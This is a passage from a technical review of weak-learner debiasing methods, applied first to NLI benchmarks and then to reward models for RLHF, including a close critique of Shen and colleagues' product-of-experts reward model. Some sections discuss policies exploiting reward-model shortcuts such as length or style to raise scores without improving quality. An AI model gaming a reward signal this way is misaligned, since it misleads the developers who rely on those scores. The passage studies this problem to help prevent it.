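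Sanh and colleagues report accuracy on the two halves of HANS separately, averaged over six runs. With ordinary training, BERT got 98.1% of the entailed pairs right but only 26.7% of the non-entailed pairs, where word overlap misleads. With the product of experts, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose to 56.4%, while accuracy on the entailed pairs fell to 81.1% and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. The mixed loss fell between the other two on all three measures, with 41.4% on non-entailed pairs, 94.5% on entailed pairs and 83.3% on MNLI.

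The product of experts raised overall HANS accuracy from about 62% to 69%, a much smaller gain than on the non-entailed half alone. Some of the improvement on that half came from predicting entailment less often, but the model also became better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs. Ordinary BERT predicted entailment 25 percentage points more often for entailed pairs than for non-entailed ones, and the debiased model did so 38 points more often. Randomly switching some entailment predictions to non-entailment would have narrowed this gap. The gain was also uneven. On non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, accuracy rose from 10% to only 36%.

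The method helped less with shortcuts in the hypothesis alone. On MNLI-hard, which leaves out the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, ordinary BERT scored 77.0%, the product of experts 76.5% and the mixed loss 77.6%. There may have been little left to correct, since Clark and colleagues found that BERT was only about four points behind a model trained with explicit knowledge of this shortcut. Their jointly trained models gained two points on MNLI-hard and about three on HANS, but lost one point on ordinary MNLI.

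### Other datasets

A challenge set tests for one shortcut, and a model that avoids that shortcut may rely on another. Utama and colleagues therefore tested their MNLI models, trained with confidence regularisation, on four other NLI datasets. With an untargeted weak model, accuracy rose on all four, by 3.0 points on one and by about half a point on each of the others. With a weak model aimed at word overlap, accuracy rose on two and fell on two. These differences are small, but they favour a weak model that isn't tied to a single shortcut.

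Sanh and colleagues had more mixed results with models trained on SNLI, an older NLI dataset. The product of experts raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 69.7% to 74.1%. But accuracy fell from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set covering many kinds of inference, and by three points on the hard part of SNLI. Adding the ordinary loss reversed most of both drops.

Performance fell most on Quora Question Pairs. In its challenge set, PAWS, the two questions in each pair share most of their words, but most pairs are not duplicates. Utama and colleagues measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a class that a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. The product of experts raised F1 for non-duplicates in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.4. But on Quora's own data, F1 for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4, compared with 84.3 when the weak model targeted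 word overlap. F1 for duplicates in PAWS also fell, from 48.7 to 44.1.

Much of the difference between Quora and MNLI may come from how many examples the shortcut solves. *Mind the Trade-off* reports that a simple classifier using word overlap gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of Quora's training pairs, against 12% of MNLI's. Down-weighting half a dataset because a shortcut solves it also removes much of the evidence about the task. Two questions with the same words are often duplicates, and the main model still has to learn to recognise them.

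### When the weak model is too strong

None of the objectives can distinguish a shortcut from a valid strategy. The product of experts gives the main model little training signal on examples that the weak model already predicts well. As a result, with Sanh and colleagues' largest weak learner, the main model scored below chance on MNLI, although it got nearly all the non-entailed HANS pairs right.

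The gradient analysis suggests how a model can end up below chance. If w = 5 and m = −2, the main model is wrong on its own, but the joint prediction still gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, so the loss is only 0.05, against 2.13 in ordinary training. The main model can therefore be wrong on most ordinary examples with almost no loss, while the few that the weak model gets confidently wrong produce large gradients that push it the other way. As Sanh and colleagues enlarged the weak learner, the first group grew and the second shrank. MNLI accuracy dropped slightly at first and then steeply. Selecting models only by accuracy on the non-entailed pairs would have meant choosing the one that had failed at the task.

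The small models that Clark and colleagues trained separately and froze caused the same problem. One reached about 81% accuracy when trained alone to sort animal photographs into six classes. A model that accurate has probably learned some valid ways of recognising animals, which the main model then avoids.

Freezing a separately trained model does not by itself cause this failure. Clark and colleagues also froze a model that saw only the hypothesis, and the main model trained with it reached 79.8% on MNLI-hard, higher than with joint training, but its accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell to 76.9%. A hypothesis-only model cannot learn how the premise and hypothesis relate, however well it trains, whereas a model limited only in capacity or training might.

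### When counterexamples are rare

The method also needs bias-conflicting examples, in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Sanh and colleagues tested this by adding a digit to the hypotheses of 20,000 MNLI examples and varying how often it indicated the correct label. When the digit was correct in at least 60% of training examples, the product of experts was more accurate than ordinary training on test data where the digit was random. But as that share approached 100%, its accuracy dropped too, because the weak learner made almost no confident mistakes for the main model to learn from.

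A modest number of counterexamples can help. *Mind the Trade-off* added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the Quora training data. Confidence regularisation then reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training on the same data. The product of experts did worse with these additions. It again overcorrected, reaching 93% on non-duplicates but losing heavily on duplicates. Collecting counterexamples on purpose also requires knowing what the shortcut is, as the makers of PAWS did.

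### Later tests and larger models

*MiMu* (2025), a paper on reducing several shortcuts at once, still used all three objectives as standard baselines. Recent gains are often modest. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained a main model against a hypothesis-only model on SNLI. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from about 50% to 45%. The main model still had problems with negation and numbers.

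*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) claims that debiasing makes information about the bias easier to find inside the model. If that is right, a better score on a challenge set shows that the shortcut has less influence on the model's answers, but not that the model has lost the information behind it.

*UNMASK* more recently tested the product of experts with BERT and RoBERTa as main models. Its weak model used features that a language model had proposed and statistical tests had confirmed, so the experiment tests the objective but not the weak-learner assumption. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, with a standard deviation of four points across three runs. The accuracy of RoBERTa, which has a similar design but stronger pretraining, rose only from 74.5% to 78.0%. *Just Train Twice*, which repeats the examples a first model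 got wrong, gained less on HANS and lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 80.1% to 75.4%.

The smaller gain on RoBERTa suggests that better pretraining had already removed much of the overlap problem, but better pretraining doesn't remove every shortcut. On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and harmless comments, models learn to associate mentions of some identity groups with toxicity. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and group was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa. The product of experts raised it to 66.0% and 64.9%, so the stronger model gained more. This case may be more relevant to reward models, since associations with tone, style or social groups are less likely than word overlap to disappear as models improve at grammar.

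Much larger models can do NLI without training on MNLI's labels. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama and Mistral models a few worked examples in the prompt, and the best models reached 80% to 90% accuracy on several NLI datasets. They then examined 40 MNLI errors by the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found some ambiguity in every one. For a model this strong, the remaining errors on ordinary data are better evidence of disagreement between annotators than of shortcuts.

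Fine-tuning can bring the shortcuts back. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) further trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on data in which complete word overlap always meant entailment. Its accuracy on HANS pairs that break this rule fell towards zero. Prompting does not reliably prevent shortcut use, since *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that models still used shortcuts when given worked examples in the prompt.

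Reward models are usually fine-tuned language models, so they face the same risk. But there is little evidence about retraining large models to avoid shortcuts. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) found relatively few such studies, mostly on smaller models, and attributed this to the cost of fine-tuning and the danger that a model forgets what it learned before.

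## The same objectives applied to preference pairs

A preference pair is a classification example with two possible labels, depending on whether people preferred the first response or the second. The Bradley-Terry loss is the cross-entropy loss for those labels, with the difference between the two responses' scores as the logit. Reward models can therefore use the NLI objectives almost unchanged. Because there are only two labels, a little algebra gives the exact score difference that each objective favours.

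### What is left for the main model

Let p be the true probability that people prefer the first response, b the weak learner's estimate of p, and d the main model's score for the first response minus its score for the second. The logit of a probability, logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), is the inverse of the logistic function σ. The product of experts predicts σ(d + logit b), so the expected loss on the pair is

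L(d) = −p log σ(d + logit b) − (1 − p) log[1 − σ(d + logit b)].

Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. That means σ(d + logit b) = p, and the best score difference is

d* = logit p − logit b.

The main model learns the residual, the part of the preference that the weak learner's prediction doesn't explain. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) described debiasing this way for NLI.

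Reweighting has the same optimum. If people chose the first response, the pair gets weight 1 − b, and if they chose the second, it gets weight b. The expected loss is

L(d) = −p(1 − b) log σ(d) − (1 − p) b log[1 − σ(d)],

which is lowest when σ(d) / (1 − σ(d)) = p(1 − b) / [(1 − p) b]. Taking logs gives logit p − logit b again.

This agrees with a more general result. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the product of experts and reweighting by 1/p_b(c) share an optimum for any number of labels. With two labels, the weights used here, 1 − p_b(c), equal those inverse weights times b(1 − b), a factor that does not depend on which response won. With three labels, the product of experts and reweighting by 1 − p_b(c) no longer share an optimum. If the weak model gives the labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the product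 of experts raises the odds of each unlikely label against the likely one by a factor of 18, while reweighting by 1 − p_b(c) raises them by a factor of 9.5.

For preference pairs, the two methods differ only in optimisation. When d = 0, the product of experts pushes the main model towards the target exactly twice as hard as reweighting does. Close to the target, the difference depends on the weak learner's confidence. With p = 0.65 and b = 0.9, reweighting corrects a small deviation about a quarter as strongly as the product of experts does. A real reward model shares its parameters across all pairs and cannot match every target, so reweighting will tend to sacrifice accuracy on the pairs where the weak learner is confident.

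If the weak learner is a small reward model, logit b is the difference between its scores for the two responses. The main model's ideal score is then the ordinary reward minus the weak learner's score, up to a constant for each prompt. With unlimited data and capacity, developers could get the same result by training the two models separately and subtracting their scores. This applies when the weak learner is frozen. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) instead trained both experts of their reward model together.

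The residual equals quality only if the shortcut carries no information about quality once the label is known. Clark et al. used the same independence condition. A longer answer often contains more information, so a weak learner that has learned length has probably learned something about quality too. He et al. similarly warned that the accuracy of bag-of-words models in NLI does not come entirely from dataset bias.

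### When an overconfident weak learner reverses a preference

Suppose people prefer the longer of two equally good responses 65% of the time, a logit of 0.62. The 65% is slightly higher than the 56% to 63% that Singhal and colleagues found in real datasets, where quality also varied. Ordinary training gives the longer response a bonus of 0.62. Now add a weak learner that has learned length and is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the observed frequencies. It predicts b = 0.65, so the residual is zero and the main model ignores length.

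If the weak learner instead gives b = 0.9, its logit is 2.20 and the residual is −1.58. The main model now penalises length, and this bias is two and a half times as large as the original bias towards length. On its own, the main model predicts that people would choose the longer response only 17% of the time.

The sign flips whenever b exceeds p, for any p above one half. Xiong and colleagues prove the equivalent condition for classifiers with two labels. Utama and colleagues deliberately made their weak models overconfident. Their rule of thumb would select a weak learner much like the one in the example if it were applied unchanged to preference pairs.

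Overconfidence does less harm in NLI because many of its labels are close to certain. If p = 0.99, the same overconfident weak learner leaves a residual of 2.40, and the main model still picks the right label. Preferences near 50% don't have this margin. Xiong and colleagues' theory also predicts that poor calibration does more damage when the true label is uncertain. They suggest this is one reason calibration helped less consistently on images than on language.

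A classifier's user usually needs only the winning label, but a policy responds to the size of the score as well as its sign. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's odds between two responses by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their scores. With β = 0.5, a difference of −1.58 reduces the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by a factor of about 23. The same penalty applies to prompts where people want a long answer.

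Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured over-correction in the policy as well as the reward model, though with a different debiasing method. After they balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length went from 0.51 to −0.11. The reward model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%, and its error rate on pairs they classed as length-sensitive rose from 19% to 44%.

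Although the correlation was only −0.11, the policy trained on this reward model wrote responses with an average length of 125, compared with 198 before policy training and 261 with the uncorrected reward model. GPT-4o judged its responses better than the uncorrected policy's in 25% of comparisons and worse in 45%. The correlation alone did not determine the outcome, since another debiasing method gave a correlation of −0.07 and its policy wrote slightly longer responses than the starting model.

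Over-correction also appears in strong public reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a wordy correct answer. An older model favoured wordiness. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy. One of these, Skywork-Llama-8B, still showed a correlation of 0.27 between reward and length on RewardBench 2, so a positive overall correlation doesn't rule out a penalty on wordiness.

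A reward model can lose accuracy on pairs where the shortcut helps without being over-corrected. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reweighted the training pairs of a 9-billion-parameter reward model according to each pair's estimated effect on benchmark losses. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where the worse response was longer or more heavily formatted, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the better response was. The model was still more accurate on the second group, so the correction was only partial. Accuracy on pairs with matched style went from 70.6% to 69.1%, which suggests that the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content.

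### When the weak learner removes quality as well

Calibration does not protect against a weak learner that has learned part of the task. Suppose three features add to the logit of a preference: quality adds 1.0, a shortcut that the weak learner fully learns adds 0.6, and a shortcut that it misses adds 0.4. The weak learner also learns 0.7 of the 1.0 from quality. The table shows what each feature contributes to the score difference.

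| Feature | Ordinary reward model | Weak learner | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Caught shortcut | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Missed shortcut | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

When one response in a pair is better and the other has the missed shortcut, the ordinary reward model favours the better response by 0.6, but the debiased model favours the worse one by 0.1. Debiasing left the strength of the missed shortcut unchanged, but the shortcut became the strongest feature because the weak learner took away most of the strength of the features competing with it.

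More generally, let q be the fraction of quality that the weak learner absorbs, C the strength of the caught shortcut and M that of the missed one. Debiasing increases the weight of quality relative to all shortcuts combined only if

q < C / (C + M).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.6 and q is 0.7, so debiasing makes the balance worse. Debiasing can still help if a weak learner captures much of the quality along with nearly every shortcut, but if it captures only a small share of the shortcuts, it must capture almost none of the quality. Developers cannot measure any of these quantities directly when the shortcuts are unknown.

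Classifiers can also shift from one shortcut to another. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* cites work in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others, and it notes that the problem is harder when the shortcut is unknown. A missed shortcut harms a classifier only on inputs where it changes the predicted label, but a policy can produce the shortcut in every response whenever that raises the score more easily than improving quality does.

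The score differences also shrink, from 2.0 to 0.7 when all three features favour the same response. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that true quality improves slowly during policy training if the reward varies too little across the starting policy's responses, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying the debiased scores by a constant would restore the variation, but it would amplify the missed shortcut along with quality.

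### Calibration, annealing and mixed losses

The table below compares the remedies from NLI on the length example. It gives the main model's best score difference in favour of the longer of two equally good responses. Zero is ideal, and a negative number is a penalty on length.

| Training objective | Calibrated weak learner (b = 0.65) | Overconfident weak learner (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.62 | 0.62 |
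| Product of experts or reweighting | 0.00 | −1.58 |
| Either of these, annealed to a = 0.8 | 0.12 | −1.14 |
| Product of experts plus 0.3 × ordinary loss | 0.15 | −1.02 |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.28 | 0.23 |

With two labels, annealing multiplies the weak learner's logit by a number that falls from 1 to a. Reaching zero in the overconfident case would require a = 0.28, well below the 0.6 to 0.8 that Utama and colleagues recommend. Adding the ordinary loss with the weight that Sanh and colleagues used also leaves most of the penalty in place.

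Confidence regularisation instead flattens the teacher's prediction towards 50% without crossing it, so it cannot reverse a preference but also cannot fully remove one. This may be a good trade-off for a reward model when nobody can check how far off the weak learner is. The figures in the table assume a teacher that has learned p exactly.

The direct remedy is to calibrate the weak learner before using it. Temperature scaling divides its logit by a constant, T, chosen to minimise the loss on labelled pairs held out from its training. In the overconfident case, T would be about 3.5 and the residual would return to zero. Calibration requires no knowledge of the shortcut. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) used a similar temperature adjustment on a biased model trained without labels for the bias.

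Xiong and colleagues tested calibrating a weak model on MNLI, using one built with Utama and colleagues' recipe. Under the product of experts, temperature scaling raised the main model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.1% on MNLI and from 69.0% to 69.9% on HANS. A more flexible calibration method reached 82.3% and 70.7%. The MNLI gains are clear, but the HANS gains are within the variation between runs. The weak model's deliberate overconfidence therefore seems to have reduced accuracy. Calibrating an underconfident weak model that saw only the hypothesis slightly lowered MNLI accuracy, as the theory predicts.

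None of these remedies solves the problem of lost quality. A perfectly calibrated weak learner that had learned the whole task would give b = p on every pair and leave the main model nothing to learn. Annealing reduces the problem. In the three-feature example, multiplying the weak learner's logit by 0.8 leaves weights of 0.44 on quality, 0.12 on the caught shortcut and 0.40 on the missed one. Quality is again the strongest single feature, but the condition on q still holds, and quality still has less weight relative to the combined shortcuts than it had without debiasing.

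Developers also have to choose how strongly to debias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) varied the weight of a debiasing term in reward model training. A weight of 0.1 left the bias high, and a weight of 10 removed it but sharply reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. A weight of 1 reduced the bias substantially and gave the best accuracy. Finding that weight involved measuring the bias, which developers cannot do for a shortcut they have not identified.

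### Subtracting a named bias after training

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) corrects the scores of a reward model that has already been trained. It treats each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on one measurable characteristic, such as length. To estimate the bias at a given length, it fits a smooth curve to the scores of many responses, giving more weight to responses of similar length, and then subtracts the curve from the scores. The procedure needs no new labels or training, and it processes 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

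The method fits the reward model's actual bias, so it avoids the scale error in the length example. Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty per character lowered it only to 0.21 and made some models prefer shorter responses. Combining the fitted curve with this penalty raised RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average. Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs for training language models. Compared with using uncorrected scores, this raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for a Llama 3 model and 7 points for a Gemma 2 model.

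This method requires someone to identify the bias. It also assumes that the true reward is unrelated to length on average, so it removes legitimate preferences for longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to fit the relation between length and reward more flexibly, but someone must still identify length as the bias. Bu and colleagues instead let the prompt determine how much length should count. Their reward model's accuracy was 63.2%, slightly higher than the uncorrected model's, and its policy won more comparisons than it lost, but their approach is also specific to length.

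A correction fitted across many prompts can be wrong for the responses to a single prompt, and a policy has to choose among those responses. Fein and colleagues tested this by having reward models pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt. Their method removes a direction associated with length from the model's internal representation. It reduced the correlation between length and reward within prompts more than Huang and colleagues' method did, and it gave better length-controlled win rates.

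In principle, the weak learner's score could serve as the characteristic in Huang and colleagues' formula. Nobody would have to name the shortcut, and the fitted curve would automatically correct for an overconfident weak learner. But Huang and colleagues tested only length and formatting features such as lists and bold text. A curve fitted to the weak learner's score would also still remove any information about quality that the score contains.

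## The product-of-experts reward model of Shen and colleagues

In December 2023, Shen and colleagues published a reward model trained with the product of experts. They trained a large model jointly with a much smaller one, which was meant to absorb the preference for long responses, and then trained policies on the large model's scores alone. This is still the closest direct test of weak-learner debiasing on text reward models, but the reported results are now mainly of historical interest because the experiments used older language models, LLaMA and BLOOMZ with 7 billion parameters.

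### Two experts that learn together

The main expert starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned language model that later becomes the policy. The other, the "bias-only" expert, is a BLOOMZ model with 560 million parameters. Each expert assigns a single score to a response.

The bias-only expert's small size, higher learning rate and noisy input are supposed to limit it to simple patterns. Shen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the pieces of text the model reads. They describe the bias-only expert's learning rate as typically three times the main expert's, but the settings they list, 0.000008 and 0.000005, differ by a factor of only 1.6.

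Their formula for combining the experts takes the logarithm of each score, which is undefined for negative scores, and reward models often produce those. The natural reading is the usual product of experts, in which the score differences add up:

loss = −log σ(d_m + d_b).

Here d_m and d_b are the main and bias-only experts' score differences between the chosen and the rejected response. Both experts train at once, and the loss depends only on the sum of the two differences, so it stays the same if the bonus for length moves from one expert to the other. Shen and colleagues' objective has no counterpart to the extra loss that Clark and colleagues used to keep shared patterns in the small model.

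In a toy case, different learning rates alone do not separate length from quality. Suppose each expert has one weight for length and one for quality, all starting at zero. The two experts' corresponding weights receive the same gradient at every step, so they grow in proportion to the learning rates, 5 to 8. The main expert ends up with 38% of both the length bonus and the weight on quality. It is then an ordinary reward model with smaller scores and the same relative reliance on length. Any separation has to come from the experts' difference in size and from the noise.

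### How much the method assumes about length

Shen and colleagues say that their weak learner captures the length shortcut without any prior information about length. This is right in the narrow sense that neither expert receives a token count, the loss contains no length term, and nobody sorts or balances the pairs by length. *ODIN* (2024), a later method with separate outputs for quality and length, instead trains its reward model to minimise a measured correlation with length.

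The noise brings some of that information back. It blurs which word each token stands for but leaves the number of tokens unchanged, and Shen and colleagues added it specifically so that the expert would learn length. Other shortcuts spread over many tokens, such as a list format or a consistently polite tone, might also survive the noise, but a shortcut that depends on one word or one invented detail probably would not.

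It is also unclear how much effect the noise had. In Shen and colleagues' ablation with BLOOMZ, the bias-only expert's accuracy on held-out preference pairs was 66.7% without noise and 66.6% with it. (They label these rows "w/o PoE" and "w/o Input Noise", but the first includes an accuracy for the bias-only expert, so "w/o" is probably a slip for "with".) Accuracy should have dropped if the noise had destroyed meaning that the expert was using, so either the expert was already relying on features that survive noise or the noise was too weak to matter.

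Length was a reasonable target. In a side experiment on summarisation, without debiasing, removing the KL penalty raised the average summary length from 51 to 220, and GPT-4 preferred the policy with the penalty by 58% to 42%. But length is the only shortcut that Shen and colleagues measured after debiasing, so their results can show that a weak expert reduces a shortcut it was never given as an input, but not that it removes shortcuts nobody was looking for.

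### Effects on length and on human judgments

The preference pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and from the related rm-static dataset. On HH-RLHF, debiasing lowered the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.39 to 0.24 for the BLOOMZ reward model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.14.

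These correlations poorly predicted how much policy training lengthened responses. BLOOMZ had the strongest correlation, yet ordinary policy training on HH-RLHF lengthened its responses only from 502 to 513. Alpaca had the weakest, and its responses grew from 513 to 689. With the debiased reward model they grew to 586, so debiasing prevented a little over half of the increase. Shen and colleagues give no unit for length, but it is probably characters, since some of these lengths exceed their 512-token cap on responses.

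Human judges compared Alpaca's responses after debiased and ordinary policy training. The debiased policy scored 57.5%, with a tie counted as half a win, so its wins exceeded its losses by 15 percentage points. It scored 59.6% when GPT-4 was the judge and 61.4% on AlpacaFarm, an automated evaluator. Shen and colleagues don't report how many samples the human judges compared, only that the number was limited. With 100 comparisons and no ties, 57.5% would be one and a half standard errors above an even split, so the human result alone would be weak evidence.

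All three judges also favoured the debiased policy less strongly over the starting model (54.2% in the human evaluation) than over the ordinary policy. This suggests that ordinary policy training had made the responses slightly worse than no policy training, and that part of the debiased policy's advantage came from avoiding this damage. In one published example of this kind of damage, the ordinary policy responded to a violent demand about politicians by writing both sides of an imaginary conversation, 962 characters long, while the debiased policy refused in 294 characters. Fewer such failures would also reduce the average length, even if normal answers stayed just as wordy.

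### Reward models that disagree

Shen and colleagues also scored the policies with five reward models, including an outside one based on the language model GPT-J. As a control, they trained one more Alpaca policy on the bias-only expert's scores. The table gives the Alpaca results for GPT-J and for the debiased LLaMA reward model. The two reward models use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

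| Policy | Length, HH-RLHF | GPT-J, HH-RLHF | Debiased LLaMA, HH-RLHF | Length, rm-static | GPT-J, rm-static | Debiased LLaMA, rm-static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 513 | 0.191 | 2.15 | 532 | 0.193 | 2.81 |
| Ordinary reward model | 689 | 0.241 | 2.88 | 721 | 0.291 | 3.41 |
| Debiased reward model | 586 | 0.221 | 2.85 | 617 | 0.289 | 3.43 |
| Bias-only expert | 684 | 0.148 | 2.93 | 713 | 0.152 | 3.85 |

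GPT-J, the outside reward model, scores the debiased policy slightly lower than the ordinary one, both here and in the four comparisons that use BLOOMZ and LLaMA policies. GPT-J may itself favour longer responses, in which case successful debiasing would lower its score slightly. Even so, the evidence that quality improved comes from the win rates, not from GPT-J's scores.

The last row, for the policy trained on the bias-only expert, is harder to explain. That expert is supposed to contain the shortcut, so a reward model without the shortcut should give this policy a low score. But the debiased LLaMA model gives it the highest score on both datasets. On rm-static, it scores 0.42 higher than the policy trained with debiasing, a margin about two-thirds as large as that policy's gain over the starting model. GPT-J gives the same policy the lowest score, below the starting model.

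Length does not explain this, because the bias-only policy's responses are slightly shorter than the ordinary policy's, yet the debiased LLaMA model scores them 0.43 higher on rm-static. They must have some other feature that this reward model scores highly and GPT-J does not. The feature could be real quality that GPT-J's scores don't reflect, but it is more likely a second shortcut that both experts learned, because the bias-only expert had less capacity and noisier input. The other three reward models also rank the bias-only policy first on rm-static. The method was supposed to handle this kind of shortcut, one that nobody had named.

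### A weak expert almost as accurate as the main one

In the ablation, an ordinary BLOOMZ reward model reached an accuracy of 66.9%. With the product of experts and noise, the main expert reached 67.5% and the bias-only expert 66.6%. A further experiment varied model size:

| Size | Accuracy of main expert | Accuracy of bias-only expert | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 57.1% | 56.4% | 0.7 |
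| 1.7B | 59.8% | 59.3% | 0.5 |
| 3B | 63.2% | 62.3% | 0.9 |
| 7.1B | 67.5% | 66.7% | 0.8 |

Shen and colleagues do not say which expert's size the rows give. If both experts have the listed size, the last row pairs two 7.1B models, and its close match with the ablation suggests that the ablation also used two 7.1B models, contrary to the stated settings. If the size is only the bias-only expert's, a 560M bias-only expert lowered the accuracy of a 7B main expert to 57.1%. If it is only the main expert's, the bias-only expert stayed at 560M, but its accuracy rose by ten points as the main expert grew. No reading fits the rest of the paper completely, so the accuracy of the 560M expert in the main experiments could be 56% or 67%.

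Utama and colleagues aimed for a weak model with 60% to 70% accuracy. An expert with 66.7% accuracy is within that range, but they chose the range for a task with three labels, where guessing gives 33% and the full model reached 84.5%. Their weak model was therefore supposed to achieve between half and three-quarters of the full model's improvement over guessing. For preference pairs, guessing gives 50% and the ordinary reward model reached 66.9%, so the same fractions correspond to about 59% to 62%. The expert at 66.7% achieves almost all of the ordinary model's improvement, and the one at 56.4% is slightly below the adjusted range.

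A small gap in accuracy does not prove that the weak expert learned the task. Noisy labels limit the accuracy of any reward model, and if shortcuts are enough to get most of the predictable pairs right, a model that relies only on shortcuts will come close to that limit. Two models with the same accuracy may also get different pairs right, and Shen and colleagues do not report how often their experts agreed.

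The main expert's own accuracy is more informative. In NLI, the product of experts lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by three to four points, because the main model stopped using shortcuts that still worked there. Here the main expert gained 0.6 points on data like its training set, although the bias-only expert could predict almost as much, so the main expert seems to have given up very few shortcuts. The toy case would produce this pattern, because its two experts learn much the same function and share it between them. The fall in BLOOMZ's length correlation shows some separation between the experts, but there was hardly any for LLaMA. Smaller scores could also make a policy drift less and so write shorter responses, but Shen and colleagues normalised the rewards during policy training, which should largely rule this out.

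### Comparisons and successors

There appears to be no published replication of the experiment, and no later paper that compares its own text reward model directly with this one. The method did influence the design of later ones. Bu and colleagues cite the product of experts as the inspiration for their reward model, which has separate outputs for quality and length, but they train both outputs on measured token counts. They compared their model with *ODIN* and with length-balanced data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* alternates every eight steps between training the reward model and training a small model that fits the length bias. These successors kept a second component for the shortcut, but they require someone to name the shortcut first. Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published methods for mitigating biases in preference learning and found that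 the evidence needed to certify that a method had removed a bias was not reported for any of them.

The closest successor that keeps an unnamed shortcut works with images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that judge answers to questions about pictures. Their weak model has the same 8-billion-parameter starting point as the main model but never sees the picture. Both train at the same time, and each pair's loss in the main model is multiplied by

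weight = L_text / (L_main + L_text),

where L_text and L_main are the two models' current losses on that pair. If the main model is undecided (a loss of 0.69), a pair that the text-only model gets right by two points has a weight of 0.16, and one that it gets wrong by two points has a weight of 0.76.

On data like its training set, the text-only model was on average only 1.2 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model, but this small gap did not prevent reweighting from working. When Li and colleagues tested each reward model on the two datasets it had not trained on, reweighting raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5%, though it lowered accuracy on familiar data by 1.2 points. The result differs from Shen and colleagues' because the text-only model does not receive the image. However large it is, it cannot learn to check an answer against an image, just as a hypothesis-only model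 in NLI cannot learn inference.

The shortcuts also went beyond length, since the text-only models stayed highly accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs for length. In one dataset, where the rejected answers were good answers with false details inserted, the models had learned to spot descriptions unrelated to the question. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers, the reweighted version did better in all nine comparisons. One ordinary reward model had picked answers that scored 39.9 on a benchmark where unselected answers scored 43.4, and reweighting raised its score to 44.5. But picking among fixed answers is a milder test than training a policy, and text reward models have no picture to withhold. The nearest equivalent would be to hide the prompt from the weak model, but a model that sees only the responses can still judge clarity, and often accuracy.

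Other recent methods target several shortcuts without a weak expert. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's internal representation in two and let only one part determine the score. They train the other part to be useless for predicting preferences, whereas a bias-only expert is supposed to predict them well. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) similarly trains the reward model on a representation meant to be free of bias, and tests it on sycophancy and concept bias.

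*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reweights preference pairs, as Li and colleagues do, but bases the weights on how much the current reward model's scores change when simple rules alter a response's formatting, wordiness or tone. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, from 69.0% to 73.1%. When the weights were computed only once, before training, accuracy was 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. This shows that reweighting by a poor estimate of shortcut reliance can be worse than not reweighting. It does not show that freezing a weak learner would fail, because a trained weak learner's predictions are not the same as an untrained reward model's sensitivities.

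## Whether easy preference pairs are the biased ones

Shen and colleagues' bias-only expert predicted preferences almost as accurately as the main expert. Either shortcuts account for most of what a reward model can learn from such data, as weak-learner debiasing assumes, or much of quality is also easy to learn.

### Length in the easy pairs

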